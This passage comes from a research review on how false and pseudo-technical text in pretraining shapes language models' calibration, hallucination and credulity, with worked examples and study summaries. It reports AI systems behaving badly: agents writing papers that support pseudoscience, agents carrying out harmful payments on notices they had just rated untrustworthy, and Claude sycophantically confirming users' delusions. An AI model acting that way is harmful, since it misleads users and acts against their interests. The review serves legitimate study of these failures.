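This kind of harm did not show up on broad benchmarks either. In a separate test, a 9-billion-parameter model trained on false capitals scored only 0.3 percentage points lower on MMLU than the same model trained on true ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer who judged a filter by MMLU alone could conclude that removing the false statements had not helped.

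### A niche topic with 80 unsound pages

A filter can change which answer the model learns when the false pages agree with each other and outnumber the true ones. Suppose a corpus has 100 pages on a niche topic, such as a branded supplement, and 80 of them are false. If all 80 repeat the seller's account, that account outnumbers the truth by four to one. But if they are split evenly among 20 different false claims, each claim appears on only four pages, so the truth, with 20 pages, is the most common answer even before filtering.

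Suppose 80 of 100 pages are unsound. A filter that removes 90% of the unsound pages and 5% of the sound ones leaves eight unsound and 19 sound pages, so the unsound share falls from 80% to about 30%. But filters can also remove sound pages that quote false claims to refute them. If this filter removes half the sound pages for that reason, eight unsound and ten sound pages remain, and the unsound share is 44%.

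The voting model of Mohri and colleagues also covers imperfect filters. With p again the share of the vote for the correct answer, and k_T and k_F the fractions of true and false pages that the filter keeps, filtering lowers the language model's error by

−log( p + (1 − p) · k_F / k_T ).

The result is positive whenever k_F is smaller than k_T, so a filter helps if it keeps false pages at a lower rate than true ones. The table applies the formula to the 100 pages, with every page counting equally. The last row adds an invented filter that selects for presentation, keeping half of the seller's polished pages but only a quarter of the sound ones.

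| Filter | Unsound pages | Sound pages | Unsound share | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 80% | 0 |
| Catches 90% of unsound pages, drops 5% of sound ones | 8 | 19 | 30% | 1.26 |
| Catches 90% of unsound pages, drops half of sound ones | 8 | 10 | 44% | 1.02 |
| Rewards presentation | 40 | 5 | 89% | −0.59 |

The filter that removes half the sound pages still provides most of the benefit of the more careful one, because it also removes so many of the seller's pages. It would make the mix worse only if it removed more than 90% of the sound pages, whereas the filter for presentation does make the mix worse.

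The formula probably understates the harm of losing refutations, because it weights every sound page equally. Of the 20 sound pages, perhaps ten explain why the seller is wrong and ten only describe the plant or report its price. If the filter drops the ten refutations, the eight unsound pages are the only ones left that address the seller's claim.

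## What unsound text does to calibration

In the supplement example, a careful filter made the true account more common than the seller's. A model trained on the remaining pages would usually answer correctly, but a user also needs to know how far to trust each answer. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) uses the standard example of a weather forecaster. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days.

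### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, define as follows. Sort a model's n answers into bins by confidence, and for each bin B compare the average confidence with the share of right answers:

ECE = Σ (|B| / n) · |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|.

Here is an invented model that answers 100 questions:

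| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.18, all of it from overconfidence.

A low ECE doesn't make a model reliable. This one gets 63 answers right. If it gave the same answers with 63% confidence in each, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not help anyone pick out the wrong ones. Bihani and Rayz also found low ECE in older text classifiers that relied on superficial cues. On a news-sorting task, BERT had an ECE of 0.01, yet 97% of its predictions rested on shortcuts, such as taking the word "President" as a sign of world news. A language model that relies on technical style could similarly look well calibrated, because that style usually accompanies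 true claims, and then fail on pages that only copy the style.

The result also depends on the mix of test questions. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) tests a method for turning a model's likelihoods into a probability that a claim is true. The method's ECE was about 0.1 when half the test claims were false, but reached 0.4 as the share of false claims moved towards 10% or 90%. Good calibration on trivia therefore doesn't reliably predict good calibration on topics where sellers wrote most of the pages.

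### Probabilities, stated confidence and tone

"Confidence" can mean the probability a model assigns to an answer, the confidence it states when asked, or the tone of its prose. A model asked about the over-unity motor could put 60% of its probability on the seller's account, state a confidence of 95%, and write "The motor delivers 115 watts" without qualification.

A model's stated confidence reflects more than its token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found that models compute a confidence signal while answering and store it just after the answer. This signal explained variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not.

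However, a model's stated confidence can still be nearly useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated stated confidence to a small set of model components, and adjusting ten of them improved calibration a lot. An experiment on unsound text that recorded only stated confidence could therefore miss a change in the token probabilities.

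### Calibrated to the corpus, wrong about the world

Suppose 30% of the statements on some question give the same false answer, the rest give the true one, and every author writes with complete certainty. If a model gives the true answer probability q, its average loss on these statements is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.7. The loss there is 0.61, and moving q up to 0.9 raises it to 0.76, so training penalises the model for getting closer to the truth. The best next-token predictor gives the false answer 30% of the time. It also sounds certain every time, because the corpus contains no hedged answers to imitate.

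Real models come close to this. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports that GPT-2 XL, after fine-tuning on two conflicting answers to the same questions, gave them average probabilities of 43% and 41%. Without a conflict, the answer got 66%. Krestnikov's experiments showed that training does not reliably favor true answers when the false ones are coherent.

Such a model is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, which compares the probability the model assigns to a piece of information with how often that information occurs in the kind of text it learned from. Its calibration about the world depends on how the false statements are distributed. The table assumes that there are 1,000 questions with ten statements each, that 30% of all statements are false, and that the model copies the frequencies.

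| Where the false statements are | Confidence in the top answer | Top answers that are right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three on every question | 70% | 100% | 0.30 |
| Ten on each of 300 questions, none elsewhere | 100% | 70% | 0.30 |

Both models have the same ECE, but the one in the top row assigns too little confidence to right answers, while the one in the bottom row assigns 100% confidence to 300 wrong ones. Text about branded supplements and motors probably looks more like the bottom row.

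Filtering can reduce a model's calibration error and also change it from overconfidence to underconfidence. Before filtering, 80 of the 100 supplement pages were false, so a frequency-copying model would be 80% confident in the seller's account, which is wrong. After filtering, eight false pages and 19 sound ones remain, so the model would be 70% confident in the truth. The gap between confidence and accuracy on that topic falls from 0.8 to 0.3.

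In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why pretraining produces calibration. If a model were 70% confident on questions where it was right 60% of the time, lowering that confidence would reduce its loss, and pretraining tends to make such easy improvements. To test this, they sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models (models without post-training), from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, were well calibrated on four sets of maths and factual questions when they answered directly.

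The argument holds only for questions whose answers follow the same distribution as the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect that models may be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built from common misconceptions. Pseudo-technical claims should cause the same problem wherever they are common in the corpus.

### False statements from error-free text

Even if a filter removed every false statement from the training data, the model would still make some up. Kalai and Vempala prove this for arbitrary facts, which no rule predicts. Their example is what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. A technical example might be the melting point of an obscure compound that one laboratory measured once.

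The proof uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a corpus contains a million true statements of arbitrary facts, and 200,000 of them state a fact that appears only once. Then about 20% of further statements from the same source would report facts that aren't in the corpus. A calibrated model has to leave about 20% of its probability for facts outside the corpus. It can't distinguish those facts from the far more numerous falsehoods that are also absent from the corpus, so almost all of this probability goes to falsehoods.

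In the simplest version of the result, with at least 99% probability over the choice of training data,

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300·F/H − 7/√n,

where F is the number of true facts, H the number of plausible falsehoods and n the number of training documents, each with at most one fact. The proof also assumes that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true on average. With a million documents and a million falsehoods for every fact, the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.007. A perfectly calibrated model would then produce falsehoods in at least 19% of its statements of this kind.

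The bound doesn't apply to facts that appear many times or follow from a rule, such as arithmetic. It therefore doesn't explain why a model would endorse the over-unity motor, because textbooks repeatedly state the conservation of energy.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports simulations in which false output rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once, as the theory predicts. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, halved false output in some cases but made calibration worse. This fits the formula, under which a model can go below the floor on false output only by being miscalibrated.

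Filtering can remove errors that a model would copy, but it can't remove this floor and can raise it. Suppose every fact appears on exactly two sound pages, and a filter keeps each page with probability k, independently of the other. Of every 100 facts, 200k(1 − k) end up on a single page, and 200k pages remain, so the share of remaining statements seen only once is 1 − k. That share was zero before filtering, and it rises to 5% if the filter wrongly drops 5% of sound pages, or to 50% if it drops half. Widely repeated facts are much less likely to be left on a single page, so the damage would fall mainly on specialised subjects, where unsound text is also most likely to dominate.

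### Flawed data and grading that rewards guessing

A sequel, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), extends the result to other kinds of error. Any language model can be used to classify statements as valid or invalid by checking whether it gives a statement more than some threshold probability. The rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice this classifier's error rate, minus some correction terms. This bound covers errors that come from a poor model as well as from rare facts.

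The proof again assumes error-free training text. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates with realistic data, and they list "garbage in, garbage out" as a separate cause of errors. They don't analyze that cause formally, so there is no theorem yet for how much pseudo-technical text raises the error rate. They note that post-training reduces some copied errors, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

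A model could avoid most false statements by answering "I don't know" when unsure, but the usual grading discourages it. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine give no credit for that answer and one gives partial credit. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

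p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, although the paper misprints it as 2.

This would help with the compound whose melting point appears once, if the model spreads its probability over many values and so stays below the 75% threshold. It would not help with the supplement, because a model that copied the unfiltered pages would be 80% confident in the seller's account, which is above the threshold, and would answer wrongly. Better grading can't correct confidence that comes from the corpus, so a developer would still need to remove or correct those pages.

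### Hedges and certainty markers

Adding a phrase such as "I'm certain" to a prompt can make a model less accurate than adding an expression of doubt. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) added 50 phrases to trivia prompts, just before the model's answer. GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after phrases that express doubt and 40% after phrases that express certainty. On one set of questions, its accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". The gap was smaller in GPT-4, which was right 82% of the time after expressions of doubt and 79% after expressions of certainty.

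Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in the Pile, an open training corpus that includes question-and-answer pages from Stack Exchange. On those pages, phrases like "I'm sure" occurred 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers, while phrases like "It could be" occurred 222 times in questions and 436 times in answers. For example, someone asking for help might write "I'm sure it's a simple error", and someone answering might write "I think this should work". A model could easily learn from this to associate expressions of certainty with not knowing the answer. But Zhou and colleagues didn't retrain a model on altered text, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

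Newer models still respond inconsistently to words that express doubt or certainty. According to *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026), inserting "possibly" into test statements improved the calibration of Google's Gemma 3 models. But "certainly" also reduced overconfidence in two instruction-tuned versions, when it should have done the opposite.

In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) traced models' stated confidence back to training documents. For each answer, they retrieved ten documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a confidence score. They estimated each document's influence by comparing how training on it and training on the model's response would change the model's weights. In OLMo2-13B, the question-and-answer documents had more influence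 than the confidence documents in about 44% of pairings, compared with 59% in the smaller OLMo2-7B. Xia and colleagues suggest that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. The evidence is mixed, because the question-and-answer documents had the higher average influence score in the 13B model. The scores are also estimates, not results from retraining.

*It's All Training* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Developers at PleIAs and several universities wrote a pretraining corpus from Wikipedia articles. Its reasoning uses symbols to mark claims as certain or uncertain, and a fifth of its queries call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. The developers asked the trained models questions about 500 Wikipedia subjects and measured the share of the models' claims that the articles supported.

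| Model size (parameters) | Mostly "certain" symbols | Mostly "uncertain" symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 56 million | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| About 350 million | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| About 600 million | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 13 billion, 1 billion active at a time | 0.50 | 0.41 |

All but the smallest model learned to use the symbols in a way that predicted accuracy. The largest also declined to answer questions about 67% of subjects outside its training corpus, compared with 7% for a similar model trained on web text, which would have seen more of those subjects. There was no otherwise identical model trained without the symbols, so their own contribution is unclear. Still, the experiment shows that small models can learn expressions of doubt from pretraining text.

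Pseudo-technical text should weaken this kind of signal. Suppose 70% of statements are true, and authors write 90% of the true statements and 30% of the false ones without hedging. An unhedged statement is then true 87.5% of the time (0.63 / 0.72). If authors never hedge, that falls to 70%, and the tone carries no information. Explicit phrases like "I'm certain" matter less here, because made-up biochemistry sounds confident mainly by leaving out hedges.

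### What post-training changes

Post-training often makes a calibrated base model overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were both fairly well calibrated. A version then trained with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour responses that people or other models prefer, was much less well calibrated. This is consistent with their theory, because fine-tuning on examples still rewards accurate probabilities, while preference training does not.

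Reasoning before answering can also break calibration. On maths questions, base models that wrote out their reasoning became underconfident. Their most common answer was usually right, but it made up too small a share of the 50 samples. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to pretraining being unable to correct the underconfidence, because the model can't predict its final answer when it starts to write. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on school maths and overconfident on competition problems.

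The chat format may cause some of the damage. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in that format, so they could not separate the effect of the format from the effect of the training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that these models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when it comes from a user. In *Truth in Contrast*, post-training and chat formatting consistently made models worse at separating true claims from false ones but had mixed effects on calibration.

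Developers can also use post-training to match a model's tone more closely to its confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that samples repeated answers to estimate how confident a model is in each claim, adds matching hedges, and fine-tunes the model on the result. But the hedges match the model's own confidence, so a model that is 80% confident in the supplement seller's account would learn to call it likely.

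Most of these measurements come from open models that are far smaller than the strongest models of late 2026 and post-trained differently, so the size of the effects may be different in the strongest models.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have varied the share of confident false technical text in pretraining and then measured calibration. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) comes closest. It compares models trained on differently filtered data and finds that, depending on the model's size, strict educational filtering can preserve or improve accuracy while making confidence less aligned with it. But this filtering selects text for educational value rather than soundness, and the study measures the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which could be perfect even if a model were 20 points too confident on every task.

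*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) found that when models trained on synthetic data, their calibration deteriorated before their accuracy did, which is another reason to measure calibration separately. *Don't Think Twice!* (2025) tested models on findings from climate reports and suggests using data ablations to separate what models absorbed in pretraining from what they can work out.

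A suitable experiment could use 1,000 invented compounds, with ten statements of each one's melting point mixed into ordinary pretraining text. In one corpus, all the statements would be true. In the others, 30% would be false, either three for every compound or all ten for 300 compounds. Each corpus with false statements would have two versions, one that states everything flatly and one that hedges only the false statements. The share of facts that appear only once would be the same in every corpus, so that Kalai and Vempala's floor could not explain any difference between them.

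The developer would train models of several sizes on each corpus and record their sampled answers, their stated confidence and the tone of their prose. Comparing the answers and confidence with the true melting points and with the frequencies in the corpus would show which of the two the models are calibrated to. The developer would then give every model the same post-training and repeat the measurements. If models trained on the hedged and flat versions sounded different before post-training but equally certain after it, filtering out confident prose would barely change a finished model's tone, though removing the false claims could still improve its probabilities.

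A second experiment could use real pages. The developer would train one model on a corpus without the pages that Essential-Web labels "technically flawed", and another on a corpus missing the same number of other pages, matched for subject, length and educational score. The developer would then test both models on claims from the flawed pages, with experts supplying the right answers, to measure calibration where the filter should matter most.

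## Whether training on unsound text makes a model credulous

Credulity is a model's readiness to accept or build on an unsound claim in a prompt or document. A model that answers well from memory can still be credulous. Users paste unsound claims into prompts and search tools retrieve them, so a model can encounter them even if its training data was filtered. Filtering could only change how the model responds to these claims, and there are plausible arguments that it would make the model either more or less credulous.

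### Credulity, false belief and sycophancy

A model with a false belief produces a falsehood even when nobody has suggested it. For example, it outputs 115 watts when asked how much power the over-unity motor delivers, because it learned that figure from resellers' pages.

A credulous model may never have come across the motor. When a user gives it the seller's page and asks how soon the motor will pay for itself, the model multiplies 115 watts by the price of electricity, even though it could explain what is wrong with the 115-watt figure if asked.

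Sycophancy means agreeing in order to please. A sycophantic model reads the same page and correctly works out 18 watts. When the user replies that he built the motor himself and is sure of the higher figure, the model apologises and agrees with him.

A tester can distinguish credulity from false belief and sycophancy by changing the prompt. If the model still says 115 watts without the page, it has a false belief. If it accepts the figure from the user but not from a stranger's page, it is being sycophantic. The test also needs sound claims that look surprising, to catch a model that avoids credulity by rejecting everything and would therefore be useless for reading papers.

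### Imitation or exposure

What could be called the imitation hypothesis says that a model trained on unsound text learns to continue bad arguments in its own voice. On the web, a paragraph of free-energy physics is usually followed by another, so a model lowers its training loss by predicting more of the same. Resellers and admiring commenters also treat jargon as evidence, and a model may learn to do so too. If the hypothesis is right, removing such text should make the model less credulous.

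On the exposure hypothesis, a model has to read bad sources to learn to recognise them, and a model trained only on sound text is naive. Bayes' rule shows why this could happen. A reader who meets a claim on a page should update as follows:

odds after reading = odds before × P(page makes the claim | claim true) / P(page makes the claim | claim false).

Suppose a model gives a claim a 1% chance of being true, then reads a confident technical page asserting it. If the training text included plenty of confident nonsense, such a page might be only twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, and the probability rises to 2%. If a filter had removed nearly all the nonsense, the page might be 500 times as likely, and the probability rises to 83%. A language model can learn how often a style of writing goes with true statements, though it doesn't literally do this calculation.

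The hypotheses conflict over what filtering does to a finished model, but one model can have both of the abilities they describe. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that removing toxic text from pretraining made a model worse at identifying toxicity and also less likely to produce it. A model might similarly learn both to write and to spot crank arguments from the same crank pages. Which ability it uses would then depend on the prompt and the post-training.

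### Learning which sources to trust

A model can learn that one source is more reliable than another without being told. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave famous people meaningless aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two kinds of text. Definitions linked each alias to a person, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra, and question-and-answer pairs gave facts about the aliased people. Each definition began with one of two random strings, a reliable one used only when the definition matched the answers or an unreliable one used only when it didn't.

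The team then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, with no questions to show which were right. When asked about these aliases, the model relied more on the definitions that carried the reliable string. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, and was first noticeable in models with a billion parameters. The strings resemble the source tags that developers put in front of training documents, except that here the model had to infer what each string indicated about truth.

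In a variation more relevant to pseudo-technical text, Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave some false definitions the "reliable" string and some true ones the "unreliable" string. When the strings were right 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable string more than true definitions with the unreliable one, although the training questions contradicted the false ones. Technical register could work like the reliable string. Most pages with equations and units are roughly right, so a model that learned to treat the register as a sign of truth would also absorb the motor page. A filter that removed most pseudo-technical text would make the register an even better sign of truth, so the model might absorb the remaining unsound pages more readily.

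This is still a toy result about what a model absorbs in training. When the team put the definitions in the prompt instead, the model used them but did not treat the sources differently. On some questions, the model did better with a string it had never seen than with the reliable one, which the team could not explain. Models may use some source cues and ignore others, since famous names made no difference when Slocum and colleagues implanted falsehoods.

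### Truthful and untruthful personas

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that models use shared features, such as formality and agreement on certain facts, to group authors into a truthful "persona" and an untruthful one. The model would then infer from a prompt which persona is likely to be writing and answer accordingly.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on true answers to most of the questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark. On 164 other questions, whose answers it could not have worked out from the training ones, its share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers instead lowered the share to 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain. Part of the gain may arise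 because "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers cut it to 31%.

Joshi and colleagues also trained small models on invented arithmetic, where each operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction. Each equation was labelled with an author. In one version, some authors nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. The model then predicted that an author who was truthful on three operators would be truthful on a fourth, which it had never seen that author use. In another version, every author the model saw use all the operators was right about some and wrong about others. The model then tended to give false answers on the fourth operator for a new author who had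 been truthful on the other three.

The model with consistent authors appeared to compute both the true and the false answer before outputting one. For the unfamiliar operator, a probe could read the true answer from the model's activations with at least 92% accuracy and the false one with at least 79%, whoever the author was. If large models work the same way, learning a false answer doesn't displace the correct one, and post-training only has to change which one the model outputs.

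Pseudo-technical text is a hard case for this theory because its authors write like truthful ones. A model that sorted authors mainly by register would group the motor seller with textbook authors. Joshi and colleagues don't know which features their models used. They also didn't train a model without the untruthful authors, so their experiment can't show whether leaving them out would make a model credulous.

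### What persuades a model

The imitation hypothesis includes the idea that models learn to treat a technical style as evidence, but one experiment gives reason to doubt this. For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web paragraphs that disagree on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", told it to use only that text, and recorded its answer. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

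They then edited the paragraphs and measured how the win rate changed. Adding scientific references, using technical language and making other style changes generally had no effect or made a paragraph less persuasive. Making a paragraph more relevant to the question helped a lot, even when the only edit was a new first line saying that the text was about the question.

Technical style did not especially sway the five models in the study, which included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 Chat. But their preference for relevance also favors the motor seller's page, which is all about the motor, over the textbook page that refutes it without mentioning the product. The models are from 2023, and newer ones may weigh evidence differently.

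Models can also follow advice that they have every reason to ignore. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested Gemma and Qwen models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The prompt named the option that some predictor had chosen and stated how accurate the predictor was. If a predictor is right with probability a and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other three options, its choice should multiply the odds of that option by

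a / ((1 − a) / 3).

At 25% accuracy this is 1, so the advice should change nothing, and at 0% the advice should rule the option out. Both models moved substantially towards the chosen option in both cases. This suggests that merely mentioning an answer makes a model more likely to give it, whatever the model has learned about sources.

### Toxic text as an analogy

The best experimental support for the exposure hypothesis comes from toxic text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean text from C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in five-point steps.

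The team then tried several ways to make the models less toxic, including activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activations in a chosen direction while it writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on prompts from ToxiGen, a set of texts about minority groups.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
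| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic, as the imitation hypothesis would predict, but every treatment worked better on the model trained with it. The last row makes the method look better than it is, because strong steering also damaged this model's general ability to predict text more than it damaged the clean model's (a loss of 3.23 against 2.88). It is fairer to compare weak steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the clean one. The 4chan model was still less toxic, and its loss was only 2.65. The benefit of steering shrank beyond about 10% 4chan text.

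Li and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. A model has more concepts than dimensions to put them in, so their directions overlap. The team measures the entanglement of concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8 with some harmless concept, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the direction of the harmless one. In a toy model with 12 concepts in four dimensions, a rare concept became less entangled as the training data included more of it. The larger models showed a related effect. Probes that detect toxicity from their activations were slightly more accurate after training with 4chan text.

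The same could be true of unsoundness, but unsoundness may be harder to recognize. 4chan posts contain slurs and insults, so a model can learn what toxicity is from individual words. A false physics lesson uses the same words as a true one, so the model would have to notice that the argument fails before it could form a concept of unsound arguments. Slocum and colleagues' probes did distinguish an implanted falsehood about Roman concrete from real knowledge, so a model may be able to recognize false claims about subjects it already knows. This would be much harder with a supplement it has read about only on the seller's pages.

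### A filtered model can still use what it reads

Filtering can keep a model from learning a subject without stopping it from using text about that subject. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on data from which the developers had removed biology that could help someone make a weapon. The filter first selected pages containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, and in some versions a classifier then reviewed those pages. The models scored close to chance on multiple-choice questions about the removed material, and most of their general abilities were intact.

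The team then wrote new questions from the abstracts of papers on the removed subject. A filtered model again did little better than guessing, but when the prompt included the abstract, it did nearly as well as a model trained on everything.

Every abstract in this test contained the answer and no prompt was misleading, so the test doesn't measure credulity. But a model that can use a true abstract on an unfamiliar subject can probably use a false one too, and it has less knowledge to check the text against. If a developer removed every page about a supplement from the training data, the model wouldn't learn the false belief in training, but it would still repeat the seller's page when a search tool retrieved it.

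*Deep Ignorance* (2025) suggests that filtering may work well for knowledge but poorly for propensities such as toxicity, which don't depend on precise facts. Credulity looks more like a propensity, so this would favour the exposure hypothesis. But the suggestion is speculative and rests on the same kind of toxicity experiments. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from pretraining and found that developers could still align the resulting models' behaviour on medical subjects. This counts somewhat against the idea that filtered models are helplessly naive.

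### Agents that write up pseudoscience

Current AI agents will readily write papers supporting pseudoscience. The June 2026 benchmark *PseudoBench* tested seven research agents on 200 claims, such as a design for a perpetual motion machine, drawn from Wikipedia and a Chinese forum for amateur theorists. Each agent had to plan a study, run it and write a full paper supporting the claim. Six agents ran on GPT-5.4 and one, Claude Code, on Claude Opus 4.7.

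GPT-5.4 then graded every paper on quality, faithfulness to the claim and persuasiveness. The average of the three grades is a "hazard" score, and an agent's resistance is 100 minus that score. Resistance ranged from 15.4 to 27.4 across agents. Agents refused outright in at most 4% of cases. They took between 3.5 and 14 minutes on average to write a paper.

The resistance score somewhat understates the agents' resistance because good writing lowers it. A paper that thoroughly refuted the claim, scoring 90 for quality and zero for faithfulness and persuasiveness, would get a resistance score of only 70. The instructions also told the agents to support the claim, so an agent that complied may have been obedient rather than credulous.

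A follow-up with neutral instructions comes closer to testing credulity, because it left the agent, Codex, free to disagree. Codex rejected or reversed 48.5% of the claims, up from 7%, and the persuasiveness of its papers fell from 74 to 20. *PseudoBench* counts the remaining 51.5% as supporting pseudoscience, a broad category that includes any paper that kept even a weakened form of the claim. Still, Codex failed to reject about half of a set of claims chosen for their absurdity.

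The agents held on to claims in physics, engineering and earth science more faithfully (86 to 87 out of 100) than to claims about mathematics or mystical energy (about 74). This fits the idea that models are more credulous towards text that resembles science. But mathematical claims are easier to check by calculation, so the difference may not come from style.

### Recognising a false claim and acting on it anyway

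A model can identify an error and still accept the text as correct. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) asked models to judge definitions, some of which the testers had falsified. Most models caught at least 87% of the definitions that lacked something essential. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning caught only 48%, often because it identified the flaw but leniently marked the definition correct.

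In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the same gap in agents. They wrote 196 false notices from fictional organisations, such as a request for a payment or a change of venue, and paired each with a genuine one. Each model first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7, then received a user's request to act on the notice, along with simulated tools for payments, messages and calendars. The table shows how often each model took the harmful action.

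| Model | No rating first | Rating first | Rating first, notices it rated 3 or lower | Rating first, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 75% | 63% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 83% | 73% | 79% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 97% | 72% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% | 7% |

The models acted on many notices they had just rated untrustworthy. Adding obvious signs of a scam lowered the ratings by almost a full point but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points. Harmful actions fell much further, to 54% of their former rate, when the user merely forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it. Deference to the user therefore explains a good part of the result.

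Some of these actions were also reasonable. A model has no way to check whether a fictional club has moved its meeting, and an assistant that refused every change of venue would be of little use. The warning made Gemini more suspicious, which reduced its harmful actions from 29% to 7% but also reduced its correct actions on genuine notices from 89% to 48%.

Telling a model to disregard a bad source doesn't reliably work. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models summarised two sources after being told to ignore the unreliable one, and none kept it from influencing their summaries.

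### False claims in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025 to see how often an assistant confirms false beliefs in ordinary use. About 60% involved Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model screened the conversations, and a stronger one graded those that remained for several risks, including "reality distortion potential", the risk that a conversation leaves the user with false beliefs. The severe grade for this risk covers confirming a delusion or supplying invented information.

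Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some, Claude used words such as "CONFIRMED" to agree with users who believed they were under surveillance, or that they were prophets or gods. Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by endorsing what they already thought, and seldom made up the false claim itself.

That figure is a share of all conversations, most of which contain no false claims, so it understates how often Claude accepts such claims when they come up. If 0.2% of users had brought up a delusion, for example, Claude would have confirmed 38% of those delusions. The study also provides little evidence about technical claims, because its screening step removed purely technical conversations, which might include some about home-made physics, and the beliefs it describes are mostly about people and spiritual identity. The cases are also mainly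 sycophancy, since the claims came from the user and the conversations usually escalated as Claude agreed.

### Why these tests can't show what the corpus did

*PseudoBench* suggests pseudoscience in the training data and post-training that rewards agreement with the user as causes of its results, but it tests neither. All the models in these studies of current behaviour had been post-trained, and none of the studies compared models that differed only in their pretraining text.

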